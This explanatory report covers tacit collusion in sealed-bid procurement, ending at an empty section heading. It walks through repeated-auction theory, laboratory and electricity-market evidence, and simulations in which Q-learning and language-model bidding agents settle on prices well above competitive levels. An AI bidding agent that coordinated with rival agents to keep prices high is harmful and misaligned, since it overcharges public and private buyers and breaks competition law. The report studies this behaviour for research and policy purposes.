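# Tacit collusion among AI bidding agents in sealed-bid procurement

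## What is sealed-bid procurement, and what would collusion by AI agents in it mean?

In a sealed-bid procurement auction, suppliers submit secret bids at the same time, and the lowest bidder wins the contract and receives the price it bid. Governments buy public works, goods and services this way, and private firms use the format too. *At What Cost?* (Palazzotto and Cristi, 2026) cites a figure of 12.9% of GDP for public procurement across OECD countries in 2021, and *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* (Halvorson, 2026) gives about $793 billion for US federal contracts in fiscal year 2025. Not all of that money goes through lowest-price auctions, because agencies also negotiate contracts and weigh quality. In the European Union, more than 60% of contracts go to the cheapest offer, according to *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026),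 a press release from the environmental campaign group ECOS.

Sealed-bid procurement gets the buyer a good price only if each supplier fears that a rival will bid lower. Suppliers have long avoided that competition by secretly agreeing who will win. When software chooses the bids, they may settle at a high level without anyone having proposed it.

### From notice to award

US federal purchasing is a well-documented example of sealed-bid procurement. Its rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), is being rewritten, and some agencies already use the new text. The Department of Homeland Security's *FAR Class Deviation 26-06*, for example, instructs staff to follow the new text instead of the codified rules on sealed bidding.

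Under the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, the agency first issues an invitation for bids, in which it must describe the requirement completely and warn suppliers that it will hold no discussions before award. Where the law calls for advance public notice, suppliers get at least 30 days to respond. Each supplier estimates its cost and submits a price, which it can change or withdraw until the time set for opening. Until then, the agency keeps the bids in a locked box, a safe or a restricted electronic folder. Under the codified rules in *Subpart 14.4* (2026), only government employees with a need to know may learn how many bids have come in and from whom.

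At the time set for bid opening, an official opens the bids in public, reads them aloud if practical and records them in an abstract that anyone may inspect. The contracting officer then checks that the lowest bid meets the terms of the invitation, that the bidder is fit to do the work and that the price is reasonable. Only price and price-related factors count towards the award. If two low bids are equal, small businesses get priority, and a drawing in front of three witnesses settles any remaining tie. The agency must notify losing bidders within three days and post the award on SAM.gov, the government's contracts website. Rules proposed in June 2026 would keep the posting requirement but make press announcements optional, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026).

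A supplier that lost an unclassified US tender can find out what every rival bid, by name. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the award notice must name the winner and give the number of tenders, along with either the value of the winning tender or the highest and lowest tenders considered. A losing supplier therefore learns who beat it and may learn by how much, but the notice need not show what the other losers bid. (The European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* describes a single regulation, proposed in September 2026, that would consolidate the current EU rules.) Private buyers can generally keep the results to themselves. These differences matter a good deal for tacit collusion, in which bidders respond to one another's past behaviour, because a bidding program can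 respond only to information it has.

Buyers also protect themselves against high bids. Palazzotto and Cristi note that Japan's national government sets a secret maximum price for construction work and has suppliers bid again if no bid is below it. Other buyers require a minimum number of bids. The Czech Republic requires two and China requires three, according to Ma, Marmer and Xu (2025) in *Managing Procurement Auction Failure*. They also studied Texas highway maintenance contracts between 2001 and 2003, where the state published an engineer's cost estimate but did not enforce it as a ceiling. In tenders with nine to twelve potential bidders, between 13% and 44% of winning bids exceeded the estimate.

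### The competitive benchmark

To call a bid too high, one needs to know what a competing supplier would have bid. The usual answer is the bid it would make if this auction were the only one. Suppose n suppliers each have a private cost, drawn independently and with equal likelihood from anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer accepts no bid above 1. A supplier with cost c then bids

c + (1 − c)/n.

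The second term is the supplier's margin. A supplier with a cost of 0.4 bids 0.70 against one rival but 0.52 against four, because a large margin is much more likely to lose the contract when there are more rivals.

One way to derive the formula above is to convert the procurement auction into an ordinary first-price auction, where the highest bid wins. Palazzotto and Cristi do this by subtracting every cost and every bid from the highest possible cost. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) derives the equilibrium of a first-price auction with uniform values, in which each bidder bids (n − 1)/n of its value for the item. Converting this bid back into costs gives the formula.

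We can also check the formula directly. If all its rivals follow the formula, a supplier with cost c that bids as though its cost were z wins when all n − 1 rivals have costs above z. This has probability (1 − z)^(n−1), and the supplier earns z + (1 − z)/n − c if it wins. Its expected profit is the product of these two expressions, which is largest at z = c. No supplier gains by departing from the formula, so the formula is an equilibrium.

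For example, if one of two suppliers has a cost of 0.40 and bids 0.70, it wins 60% of the time and earns 0.30 per win, so its expected profit is 0.18. Raising the bid to 0.80 cuts its chance of winning to 40%, while lowering it to 0.60 cuts its margin to 0.20. Either change reduces its expected profit to 0.16. Over many such auctions, the buyer pays an average of 0.67 with two suppliers and would pay 0.33 with five.

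Now suppose that both suppliers bid 1 every time and a coin toss decides the winner. The supplier with a cost of 0.4 expects to earn 0.30 instead of 0.18, and the buyer pays 50% more than before. But that supplier could bid 0.99, win for certain and earn 0.59. Nothing deters this in a single auction, so if bids do stay at 1, we need to explain why neither supplier undercuts the other.

The benchmark is less solid than the arithmetic makes it look, partly because it depends on the ceiling. Palazzotto and Cristi construct auctions without a ceiling, with costs fixed and known to all, in which every supplier picks at random from a range of very high bids and none can do better by bidding lower. These are equilibria of a single auction, with no history and no collusion. In real tenders, nobody outside the firm observes its costs, and bidders may not know how many rivals they face. Ma and colleagues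 estimate that, in Texas auctions with nine to twelve potential bidders, each entered with a probability of only 13% to 19%. An experimenter who assigns the costs can compute the benchmark exactly, but an investigator working from real bids has to estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong.

### How suppliers rig bids

The OECD (2025), whose bid-rigging guidelines many competition authorities draw on, defines bid rigging as a conspiracy in which companies that would otherwise compete agree to raise prices or lower quality in a bidding process. Such a group is called a ring, and rings commonly use four methods.

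In cover bidding, the ring picks a winner and the other members submit bids that they intend to lose, because the price is too high or the terms are unacceptable to the buyer. The buyer sees several bids and assumes the firms are competing. In bid suppression, members don't bid or withdraw a bid they have already made. In bid rotation, members take turns winning, sometimes so that each firm gets contracts of about equal value and sometimes in proportion to its size. In market allocation, the firms divide up customers or territories, and each either doesn't bid for the others' share or submits only cover bids for it. Rings mix these methods freely. For example, if a tender is canceled when it draws fewer than two or three bids, a ring has a reason to submit cover bids even when it would otherwise be simpler for the other members not to bid.

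Ring members that lose on purpose want compensation, and the OECD describes them receiving it through subcontracts from the winner, cash, or invoices for work that nobody did. It also notes that a ring must agree on a common plan, and that its members usually watch for cheating and have some way to punish it. All of this is easier when tenders are frequent and similar, because the ring can divide them among its members and punish a cheat by competing for the contracts assigned to the cheat. It is also easier when there are few suppliers with similar costs, the product is standard, and the buyer looks mainly at price. Public bid opening, which exists to keep officials honest, also lets ring members check that everyone bid as promised.

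These conditions can also hold when programs choose the bids. Much of what helps a ring (few bidders, frequent tenders, visible results) would also help a program connect its bid in one tender with its rivals' bids in the next.

### Two kinds of bidding agent

A learning agent is a program that adjusts its bids by trial and error from the profits it earns. In Q-learning, the usual example, the program keeps a table that estimates how much each possible bid is worth in each situation it can distinguish. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another, and after every auction it revises the estimate for the bid it made. The designer supplies no theory of auctions and no instruction to cooperate, but does decide which situations the program can distinguish. If the program's input includes the last winning price, its next bid can depend on that price. A program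 with no input can still learn which bids earn more, but it cannot follow a strategy such as "bid low after a rival bids low".

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a large language model in a loop, where the model produces a plan, the surrounding software carries out an action, and the result goes back to the model as new text. For a tender, that text might include the invitation, the firm's cost estimate, the results of earlier tenders and an instruction such as "maximise long-run profit". The model writes out some reasoning and then a bid. It doesn't need thousands of practice auctions, because its training data already include a lot about pricing, competitors and, presumably, cartels. Its output can also shift with small changes in the wording of the prompt, a weakness that Reid and colleagues point out,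 so two firms using the same model may not get the same behaviour from it.

### Agreement, tacit collusion and bad learning

The two suppliers in the earlier example both bid 1, although either could earn almost twice as much by bidding 0.99. One possible reason is that they have agreed not to undercut each other. Such an agreement is explicit collusion, and it is bid rigging whether the sales managers made it directly or through their programs.

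Suppliers may also bid high without any promise, because each expects to lose more from undercutting than it would gain. If a supplier bids 0.99 today, it wins the contract, but its rival sees the result and bids low in the next several tenders, and the profit lost there outweighs the 0.59. This is tacit collusion, in which suppliers coordinate through the published record instead of the messages used in a ring.

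The remaining possibility is that the agents have learned poorly. An agent may have tried 0.99 only a few times, early on, when its rival happened to be bidding 0.50. It earned nothing, so its estimate for that bid dropped and it has hardly tried the bid since. Both agents now keep bidding 1 because neither has learned that undercutting is profitable. Their high bids don't depend on any threat of retaliation. The buyer is overcharged by the same amount as under tacit collusion, but longer training or more experimentation might well fix poor learning, whereas better software would not obviously cure tacit collusion and could make it more stable.

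The price alone does not separate these cases. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) argues that in simulated power markets, profits above the competitive level do not establish tacit collusion, because they can have causes unrelated to coordination. Some of the high prices in its simulations supported a finding of tacit collusion, while others did not necessarily do so. A more informative test is to force one agent to undercut and observe its rival's response. If the rival bids low for a while and makes the cut unprofitable, the high price depended on a threat of retaliation. If the rival carries on as before and the undercutter keeps the gain, it did not. Researchers can run this test in a simulation whenever they like, but an authority studying past tenders can observe such a response only if a firm undercut its rivals of its own accord.

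The text that language models write before bidding can also be evidence of collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which studies markets where buyers and sellers both name prices, treats collusion as coordination combined with prices above the competitive level. It counts coordination as overt when sellers state their intention and agree to cooperate, and as tacit when they show a plan to coordinate without discussing it. It scores the sellers' written reasoning for signs of either. This definition of tacit collusion differs from the one behind the forced-undercutting test above, which is based on how bids respond. The two measures can give different results, since a model might write about keeping prices high and then undercut anyway. Q-learning programs also write no text, so the response of bids to past bids is the safer measure for comparing them with language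 models. Under competition law, the question is instead whether there was an agreement.

### Do suppliers let AI set their bids?

Some suppliers use software in bidding, but it is hard to establish how much the software decides. Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, said in a 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that contractors increasingly use bid-preparation software, pricing tools and market-intelligence products that take in third-party data. Glad gave no figures, and these tools do very different jobs.

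Bid-preparation software might only read the invitation, list the required forms and draft the technical sections, while an estimator still sets the price. This could lower prices if it reduces the cost of bidding enough to bring in more suppliers. A pricing tool also recommends a price, which a person accepts or changes. The most autonomous software computes the price and submits it without review. These categories are not always distinct in practice. Reid and colleagues describe approval checkpoints as a way to limit an agent's autonomy, but a checkpoint does little if the estimator approves every recommendation without reading it. A shared tool that takes in data from competing bidders raises a separate concern, hub-and-spoke collusion, in which the software supplier becomes the channel between them.

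There are more concrete examples on the buyers' side. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators that make binding deals with suppliers. According to Glad, public purchasers increasingly use machine-assisted bid evaluation, and Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) notes that no US federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use it. These examples involve negotiation or evaluation by the buyer, so they are at best indirect evidence about sealed bids. The deals do show that large companies will let software commit them to a price, which makes autonomous bidding by suppliers more plausible.

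Judging how far experiments with bidding agents apply to real tenders would require data that are missing: what share of suppliers use a pricing tool, how often a person changes its recommendation, whether the tool uses past tender results, and how many rivals in one market rely on the same product. Tender files are unlikely to provide these data. The sealed-bidding chapter of *FAR Overhaul* has officials record who bid and how much, but does not require bidders to disclose whether a person or a program chose the price.

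## Can human bidders keep prices high without agreeing to?

Two people who bid against each other repeatedly can often keep the price well above the competitive level without communicating. Groups of four or more rarely manage this in the laboratory, even when any member who undercut the others would lose in the long run. They seem to struggle mostly with getting started, because groups that talk at first often keep prices high after they stop talking.

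### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose n suppliers repeatedly compete for the same kind of contract. They all have the same cost, everyone knows it, and the buyer accepts no bid above a ceiling. Let the gap between cost and ceiling be 1, so a supplier that wins at the ceiling earns a profit of 1. If there were only one auction, the suppliers would undercut one another until the winning bid was about equal to cost and nobody made a profit. This outcome is the competitive benchmark.

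Now suppose that everyone bids the ceiling every time and a lottery picks the winner. Each supplier then expects to earn 1/n per auction. With a discount factor of δ, a profit of 1 in the next auction is worth δ today, a profit of 1 in the auction after that is worth δ², and so on. The whole stream is worth

(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(n(1 − δ)).

A supplier that bids a penny under the ceiling wins for certain and earns almost 1. Suppose its rivals respond by bidding at cost in every later auction. The undercutter earns nothing from then on, so undercutting is worth 1 in total. It doesn't pay as long as 1/(n(1 − δ)) is at least 1, which rearranges to

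δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threat is credible because once the others bid at cost, no supplier can earn more by bidding differently. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, derive the same condition for sellers who split the sales when they tie, since splitting gives the same expected profit as a lottery. They also point out that talking doesn't change the incentives, because no court will enforce an illegal promise.

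Suppliers could instead take turns. The one whose turn it is bids just under the ceiling, and the others bid the ceiling or stay out. A supplier whose turn comes k auctions from now expects δ^k, then the same again every n auctions, which adds up to δ^k/(1 − δ^n). The supplier that won last time has the longest wait, with k = n − 1, so it is the most tempted to jump the queue. It holds back only if

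δ^(n−1) + δ^n ≥ 1.

The lowest discount factors that satisfy the two conditions are as follows.

| Number of bidders | Everyone bids the ceiling, lottery decides | Bidders take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Taking turns requires more patience than a lottery, even though each supplier wins equally often under both. A supplier that undercuts in the lottery gives up a chance at today's contract as well as later ones, whereas a supplier that has just won in a rotation gives up only later contracts. With two suppliers and a discount factor of 0.55, for example, the lottery is worth 1.11 to each of them, so neither undercuts. In a rotation, the waiting supplier values its future at only 0.79 and would rather undercut and take 1 now.

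These thresholds are easy to meet when tenders are frequent. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the discount factor is about 0.99 for monthly tenders and 0.62 for tenders held every five years. Taken literally, the lottery condition would let 126 suppliers sustain the ceiling price in monthly tenders. But the discount factor falls if the series might end. If each monthly tender has a 20% chance of being the last, it drops to about 0.79, which is just too low for five bidders to sustain the ceiling price.

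Even very patient bidders may not reach the ceiling, because bidding at cost forever is also an equilibrium, and so are many prices in between. Suppliers have to form the same expectation about which price to hold and what follows a cut, without discussing it. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models firms that all understand that rivals will at least match a price increase but don't know who should lead or how far to go. Prices in this model rise but settle below the best price the firms could have sustained. Tacit collusion may therefore be less profitable than a bidding ring, even where both are stable.

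### What the bidders can see

The derivation above assumes that rivals react to an undercut in the next auction. If the undercutter instead wins T contracts before anyone reacts, the condition for the lottery becomes δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n. With five bidders, the threshold for δ rises from 0.80 to 0.89 when T = 2, and to 0.95 when T = 4.

How quickly rivals react to undercutting depends on what the buyer publishes. If the buyer publishes nothing, a supplier that bid the ceiling and lost can't tell whether it lost the tie-breaking draw or a rival undercut it, so it can only grow more suspicious with each loss. With two bidders, a supplier would lose five fair draws in a row about 3% of the time, so suspicion builds fairly fast. With five bidders, it would take 16 straight losses to be that unlikely. If the buyer publishes the winning price, suppliers can tell immediately, since any price below the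 ceiling means that somebody undercut.

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) made detecting secret price cuts the central problem in the economics of collusion. Firms that have agreed on a price can each profit by secretly cutting it, so the others must infer cuts from the customers they lose or hear about them by chance. If a rival has a 1% chance of learning about any single price cut, a seller that offers the cut to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being found out. Public bid opening removes the secrecy, and Stigler called it "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting." He predicted that collusion would work better against buyers that report prices fully. He also expected it to be much harder where the important buyers keep changing, as in construction, unless bidding is open. Stigler was writing about firms policing an agreement, but bidders without an agreement have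 the same difficulty noticing a cut.

Suppliers need less information to monitor a rotation than a lottery at the ceiling. An award notice that names only the winner would be enough for a rotation, because it shows whether a supplier has won out of turn, but it would do little to help monitor a lottery. However, rotation requires more patience, as the table shows.

To take turns winning, bidders who can't communicate still have to settle the order. In *Modeling Tacit Collusion in Auctions*, Blume and Heidhues (2008) study bidders who see only who won past auctions and can't tell their rivals apart until those rivals win. They show that collusion is impossible if bidders ignore the winners' identities. Sufficiently patient bidders who use this information can overcome the lack of communication, though it still limits what impatient bidders can earn. Bidders could, for example, start a rotation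 by all bidding the ceiling price, with each winner standing aside until all the others have won. With n bidders, this settles the order after n auctions, but only if every bidder interprets the first few results the same way.

### Private costs and irregular contracts

Private costs make high prices harder to sustain. In the earlier example of two suppliers with costs between 0 and 1, a supplier that doesn't yet know its cost expects to earn 1/6 per auction if both bid competitively and 1/4 if both bid the ceiling and a lottery decides. A return to competitive bidding therefore lowers its expected profit by only 1/12 per auction. A supplier with a cost of 0.4 gains about 0.30 by undercutting, so it needs a discount factor of at least 0.78 to keep bidding the ceiling. A supplier with a cost near 0 gains 0.50, so its threshold is about 0.86, compared with 0.50 when costs were equal and known.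 With five suppliers, private costs raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92.

Part of the increase comes from the milder punishment, since suppliers with private costs still make some profit when they compete. The rest comes from the fact that a supplier occasionally has an unusually low cost and would gain a lot by taking the contract now.

A lottery is also a poor way for suppliers to divide the work, because it often gives the contract to the one with the higher cost. If the supplier with the lower cost always won at the ceiling price, each would expect a profit of 1/3 per auction. With the lottery, each expects 1/4, which achieves only half of the possible gain over competition. To get the other half, they would have to know which of them has the lower cost, and each has a reason to claim that it does.

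A ring can solve this problem if its members pay each other. *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Aoyagi, 2003) summarises McAfee and McMillan (1992) as showing that bidders in a single first-price auction can collude fully if they can make such payments, but that the scope for collusion is severely limited if they can't. Tacit colluders would find it hard to arrange payments, but they may be able to compensate each other with future contracts.

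Aoyagi shows how this could work for two bidders. In procurement terms, both suppliers report their costs to a coordinator, which tells the cheaper one to bid the ceiling and the other to stay out. The supplier that reported the lower cost then risks having the next several auctions favor its rival, which discourages false claims of a low cost. The scheme restarts after a fixed number of auctions, but if either supplier ever disobeys an instruction, both bid competitively from then on. When the bidders are patient enough and their costs are independent, they earn strictly more than under any scheme that ignores past reports. Athey and Bagwell (2001) found the best possible scheme when each bidder's private information can take only two values, such as a high or a low cost.

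These schemes rely on reports, so they describe rings better than tacit collusion. (Aoyagi notes that *dangō*, the Japanese word for collusion in procurement, literally means "to discuss".) But Aoyagi also analyses a version in which the winning bids convey the same information as the reports. *Tacit collusion in repeated auctions* (Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, 2004) proves that bidders who cannot communicate at all can still do better than under the best scheme that ignores history. The result is for first-price auctions with a reserve price of zero, which in procurement corresponds to a ceiling no lower than the highest possible cost. The proof shows that suitable strategies exist, but not how several firms would each arrive at the same one. A scheme that adjusts future turns according to past wins would be hard to infer from a list of award notices.

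Irregular contracts cause a different problem. Go back to known equal costs, and suppose that a contract S times the usual size comes up unexpectedly. Undercutting on this contract pays unless

S ≤ δ/((n − 1)(1 − δ)).

With a discount factor of 0.9, two bidders can resist undercutting each other on a contract up to nine times the usual size, but five can do so only up to 2.25 times. On a larger contract, they can reduce the temptation to undercut by all bidding lower. Five bidders could sustain half the usual margin on a contract 4.5 times the usual size. But they would all have to work out that this was the right margin and recognise the lower bids as an effort to keep prices high, when they might look just like the start of a price war.

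Uneven contracts also disrupt a rotation, since one supplier's turn may fall on a small job and the next supplier's on a large one. Lasting cost differences are another obstacle. Aoyagi assumes that costs are drawn anew for each auction, so different suppliers are cheapest at different times. If the same supplier is always cheapest, taking turns gives work to firms with higher costs. This suggests that tacit collusion is most plausible under much the same conditions that help a ring.

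### People in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can rule out secret talks, which is nearly impossible in real markets. Fonseca and Normann recruited 168 students at the University of Exeter and put them in groups of two, four, six or eight. In each period, every student privately chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. Three hundred simulated customers bought from whoever was cheapest, production cost nothing, and students who tied for the lowest price split the profit. These are the rules of a lowest-price tender with known equal costs and a ceiling of 100, although Fonseca and Normann describe it as a market with posted prices.

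Groups stayed together for at least 20 periods, after which each period had a 5/6 chance of leading to another. In the main treatments, the students first played 29 periods without communication, then 24 periods in which they could exchange typed messages for one minute before choosing their prices. Everybody saw all the prices after each period. The average lowest price, excluding the first five periods, was as follows.

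| Sellers in the group | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

If we treat the 5/6 chance of continuing as the discount factor, the condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n allows groups of two, four and (barely) six sellers to hold the price at 100. Without talk, no group ever sold at 100. Pairs got about halfway to 100, and larger groups ended up close to cost. With talk, the lowest price was 100 in 60% of periods for pairs and 75% for groups of four. Groups of eight are too large to hold a high price under the condition, but with talk they averaged 55, although their prices fell over time. The condition therefore predicts people's behavior poorly, because it doesn't account for how much talking helps and overstates how well groups that can't talk keep prices high.

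Members of the larger groups did try to raise prices. In the silent phase, the average price that students chose was 18 in groups of four and 29 in groups of eight, far above the lowest prices of 6.0 and 1.1 that customers paid. Fonseca and Normann attribute the high averages mainly to students using high prices as signals, which they did more often in larger groups. In a group of eight, a student gave up almost nothing by choosing 100, because the contract was worth almost nothing at the going price, but the attempt could succeed only if all seven others also raised their prices.

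The most revealing treatment reversed the order of the phases for groups of four, so that they talked first and then went silent. During the silence their average price was 67. Groups that stayed silent in both phases averaged 2.8 in the first and 5.7 in the second, so practice does not explain the difference. Each comparison rests on only six groups, and results varied widely among the groups that had talked. Still, incentives were identical, so they can hardly explain a gap of 61 points. The students could maintain a high price without talking but could not establish one. Investigators therefore can't safely use prices after a ring breaks up as a measure of the competitive level.

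Other experiments have found similar results. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* compares non-binding price announcements with unrestricted written messages. Announcements helped sellers coordinate on a high price only when there were two of them and they were alike. With more than two sellers, collusion without written messages remained rare. Announcing a price is a weak substitute for discussing one, perhaps because sellers can't use an announcement to agree on what happens after somebody undercuts.

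Dufwenberg and Gneezy (1999), in *Procurement and Information Feedback*, tested how learning about losing bids affects prices. Their participants played firms in a first-price sealed-bid procurement auction over 10 periods, with opponents matched at random. Prices stayed above the theoretical prediction when bidders saw the losing bids from previous periods, and converged towards it when they didn't.

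Random matching makes this result surprising. A bidder who undercuts a rival will probably face someone else in the next round, so the threat of retaliation that supports tacit collusion is weak. Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest that bidders used high prices as signals. A high losing bid can encourage others to bid high only if they see it, which they can't when only the winning price is published. The result is therefore evidence that disclosure can raise prices, but not that the bidders had settled into a pattern of reward and punishment. Disclosure doesn't always keep prices high, since the larger groups in the Exeter experiment saw every price and still ended up near cost.

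Both experiments leave out private costs, which the theory suggests would make coordination even harder. They also involve students playing for modest sums for about an hour, while managers in a real industry may face the same rivals for decades. Experience might let managers find patterns that students miss. Bidding software could gain a different kind of experience from many thousands of simulated auctions before it submits a real bid.

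### Suspected coordination in two power markets

Electricity markets provide some of the best field evidence because the same few firms bid against each other constantly and leave detailed records. Unlike the buyer in an ordinary procurement auction, the market operator buys from many generators at once, and in Alberta it pays every accepted generator the same price, whatever it bid.

From 2000 to 2017, Alberta's electricity market operator published a report 10 minutes after each hour that listed every offer from that hour without the firms' names. Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018) describe the report in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* and find that firms could often identify particular rivals from patterns in the offers. The province's market monitor suspected that some firms were "tagging" their offers so that rivals would recognize them. In its *2013 MSA Annual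 Report to Minister*, the monitor concluded that publishing the offers increased the risk of coordinated behavior.

Removing the names had done little to hide the bidders. Nazzini and Henderson, in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic “Collusion”*, report that a machine-learning program could identify the firm behind an offer with 86% average accuracy. After the monitor raised its concerns, suppliers appeared to randomise the decimals in their prices. The program's accuracy fell at first but returned to 82% within three months.

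Being able to recognise a rival doesn't prove coordination, because a large generator may profit from raising its offers on its own if the market can't easily do without its capacity. To separate the two explanations, *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown and Eckert, 2022) tests whether the firms with distinctive patterns were maximising their expected profit, given the other firms' offers. It finds that these firms could have earned more by changing their own offers, and that for one of them the missed profit was larger on days when certain patterns appeared. In a summary of this work, Brown and Eckert add that the two suspected firms raised the offers from their coal and gas plants when the distinctive patterns appeared in the published report. Other large firms did not respond in the same systematic way.

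A firm that holds back today to protect high prices tomorrow would forgo profit, so this evidence favors coordination over simple market power. It isn't conclusive, because the estimate of what a firm could have earned depends on a model of its costs and of what it knew about demand, and because firms also make mistakes. The evidence also doesn't show whether the firms made an agreement, since a distinctive pattern of decimals could be a signal they had arranged in advance or a habit that rivals learned to read.

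The size of the effect is also disputed. Analysts at the market monitor estimated that publishing the offers raised the average price by about 4%, or roughly $1.1 billion between 2010 and 2015 (Ravi, 2026, *Your bids are showing*). PYMNTS reported that the system operator considered the effect minuscule in the long run. A 4% increase is small next to the usual swings in power prices, but it adds up to a large sum. The regulator eventually ordered the operator to stop publishing the report.

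Like ordinary procurement, Germany's auctions for reserve power have paid each successful bidder its own bid. Grid operators use these auctions to buy standby capacity for correcting sudden imbalances between supply and demand. In *Do Pay-As-Bid Auctions Favor Collusion?*, Heim and Götz (2013) examined a steep price increase that higher costs did not seem to explain, and interpreted the bidding as collusive. They also found that some suppliers were pivotal, meaning that grid operators couldn't buy enough capacity without them.

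Pivotal suppliers can charge high prices without any coordination. Suppose a grid operator needs 100 megawatts and three firms can offer 60, 40 and 30. The two smaller firms can supply only 70, so the largest is sure to sell 30 megawatts even at the highest price the rules allow. Bidding that high might be profitable even in a one-off auction. When winning bidders are paid their own bids, each wants to bid just below the highest price the buyer will accept, and the last auction's result is an obvious guess at that price. Bids can therefore bunch together and follow past prices even though nobody fears retaliation. The approach used in Alberta would help to separate these explanations, because market power alone makes it harder to explain why a supplier repeatedly passes up an immediate gain from bidding lower.

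## Do learning algorithms come to bid high together?

In simulations with two bidders, simple learning agents often settle on high bids that nobody programmed. In the experiment closest to a real tender, two agents ended up bidding about 0.6 when competition would have produced 1/6 or 1/3. But the effect shrinks or disappears with more bidders, finer price steps, different starting estimates or a rival that runs different software. Researchers also disagree about whether the agents are colluding or have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

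### How Q-learning picks a bid

In a Q-learning agent's table, each row stands for a situation and each column for a bid. The cell Q(s, a) holds the agent's estimate of everything it will earn, now and later, if it makes bid a in situation s and then acts as well as it knows how. After an auction, the agent updates only the cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′)]

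Here π is the profit the algorithm just earned, δ is the discount factor, and max Q(s′) is the highest estimate in the row for the situation it now faces. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose two suppliers have no costs, the ceiling is 1, δ is 0.95 and α is 0.1. Both bid 2/3 last time and split the contract, so each earned 1/3. Earning that forever is worth (1/3)/(1 − 0.95) = 6.67, and we can suppose that one agent's table has this value for bidding 2/3 again. For a bid of 1/2 the table has only 6.00, perhaps because the agent tried it early on, when its rival was bidding low. The agent now experiments with 1/2 while its rival stays at 2/3, so it wins the whole contract and earns 0.50. If the best estimate in its new situation is also 6.67, the evidence in the square brackets comes to 0.50 + 0.95 × 6.67 = 6.83. The new estimate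 is therefore

0.9 × 6.00 + 0.1 × 6.83 = 6.08.

Undercutting was worth more than matching (6.83 against 6.67), but it still ranks lower in the table, so the agent goes back to 2/3. If nothing else changed, it would take 16 such successes to reverse the ranking.

Now suppose that the rival retaliates after an undercut, so the best estimate in the new situation is only 6.00. The evidence then puts the value of undercutting at 6.20, and the agent will never come to prefer it, however often it tries. The agent keeps bidding 2/3 in both cases, in the earlier one because it has learned too slowly and in this one because it has correctly learned that a price cut provokes a response.

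Whether the agent makes those 16 attempts depends on how often it explores. It explores by picking a bid at random with probability ε, which most designers reduce over time. A single agent in a stable environment will find the best policy if it explores enough, but two agents learning at once have no such guarantee, because each one's environment changes whenever the other changes its bids.

### Two sellers and seven possible bids

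In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Tai (2026) puts two Q-learning agents into a repeated sealed-bid tender. Both sellers have zero cost and choose from seven bids: 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1. If their bids are equal, they split the contract. Each agent sees both bids from the previous round and can base its next bid on them. The learning rate and discount factor are the same as in the example above. Exploration starts at 100% and falls below 1% by the end of 100,000 rounds.

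The two sellers each have seven possible bids, which makes 49 situations. An agent can choose any of seven bids in each situation, so the table has 343 cells. Tai counts only 49 cells and calculates that random exploration visits each about 408 times. With 343 cells, the average is about 58. That is still a fair amount of practice, but most of it comes early, while the rival is also bidding more or less at random. In the last 10,000 rounds, an agent makes a random bid fewer than 90 times, or about 15 times for each alternative to its usual bid.

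In the first run, both agents raised their bids to about 2/3 and together earned two-thirds of the largest profit available. Tai repeated the simulation 100 times. The average final bid was about 0.6, and the 5th percentile was 0.5. With three sellers, the average fell to about 1/3.

Tai compares these bids with a competitive benchmark of 1/6. If both sellers bid 1/6, each earns 1/12, and neither gains by lowering its bid to 0 or by raising it and losing. But with two sellers, both bidding 1/3 is also an equilibrium of a single auction, because each earns 1/6 from the tie and would earn the same by undercutting to 1/6 and winning the whole contract. Both bidding 0 is an equilibrium too, since neither can earn anything by raising its bid alone. Both bidding 1/2 is not an equilibrium, because each earns 1/4 from the tie but could earn 1/3 by undercutting.

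The two agents' average of 0.6 is therefore either 3.6 or 1.8 times the competitive price, depending on which equilibrium is used as the benchmark. With three sellers, a tie at 1/3 earns each seller only 1/9, so undercutting is profitable and 1/3 is no longer an equilibrium. The three agents' average is therefore also above the competitive price, but by only one step on the grid.

The coarse grid also makes high bids easier to sustain. A seller that undercuts from 2/3 has to drop to 1/2, which raises its profit by half. With one-cent steps, its profit would almost double. If the rival responded by bidding 1/6 forever, a discount factor of 0.40 would be enough to deter the undercutting, compared with 0.50 when the steps are tiny. The agents' discount factor of 0.95 would in principle support even the ceiling price, but they didn't reach it.

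Both sellers in this experiment have the same costs, which never change, so the obstacle that private costs present in the theory is absent. The experiment therefore most closely resembles frequent purchases of a standard product. In slides for the same conference, Tai suggests that drones, interceptor missiles and computing power for AI might be bought this way in future.

### A procurement game in which coordination was rare

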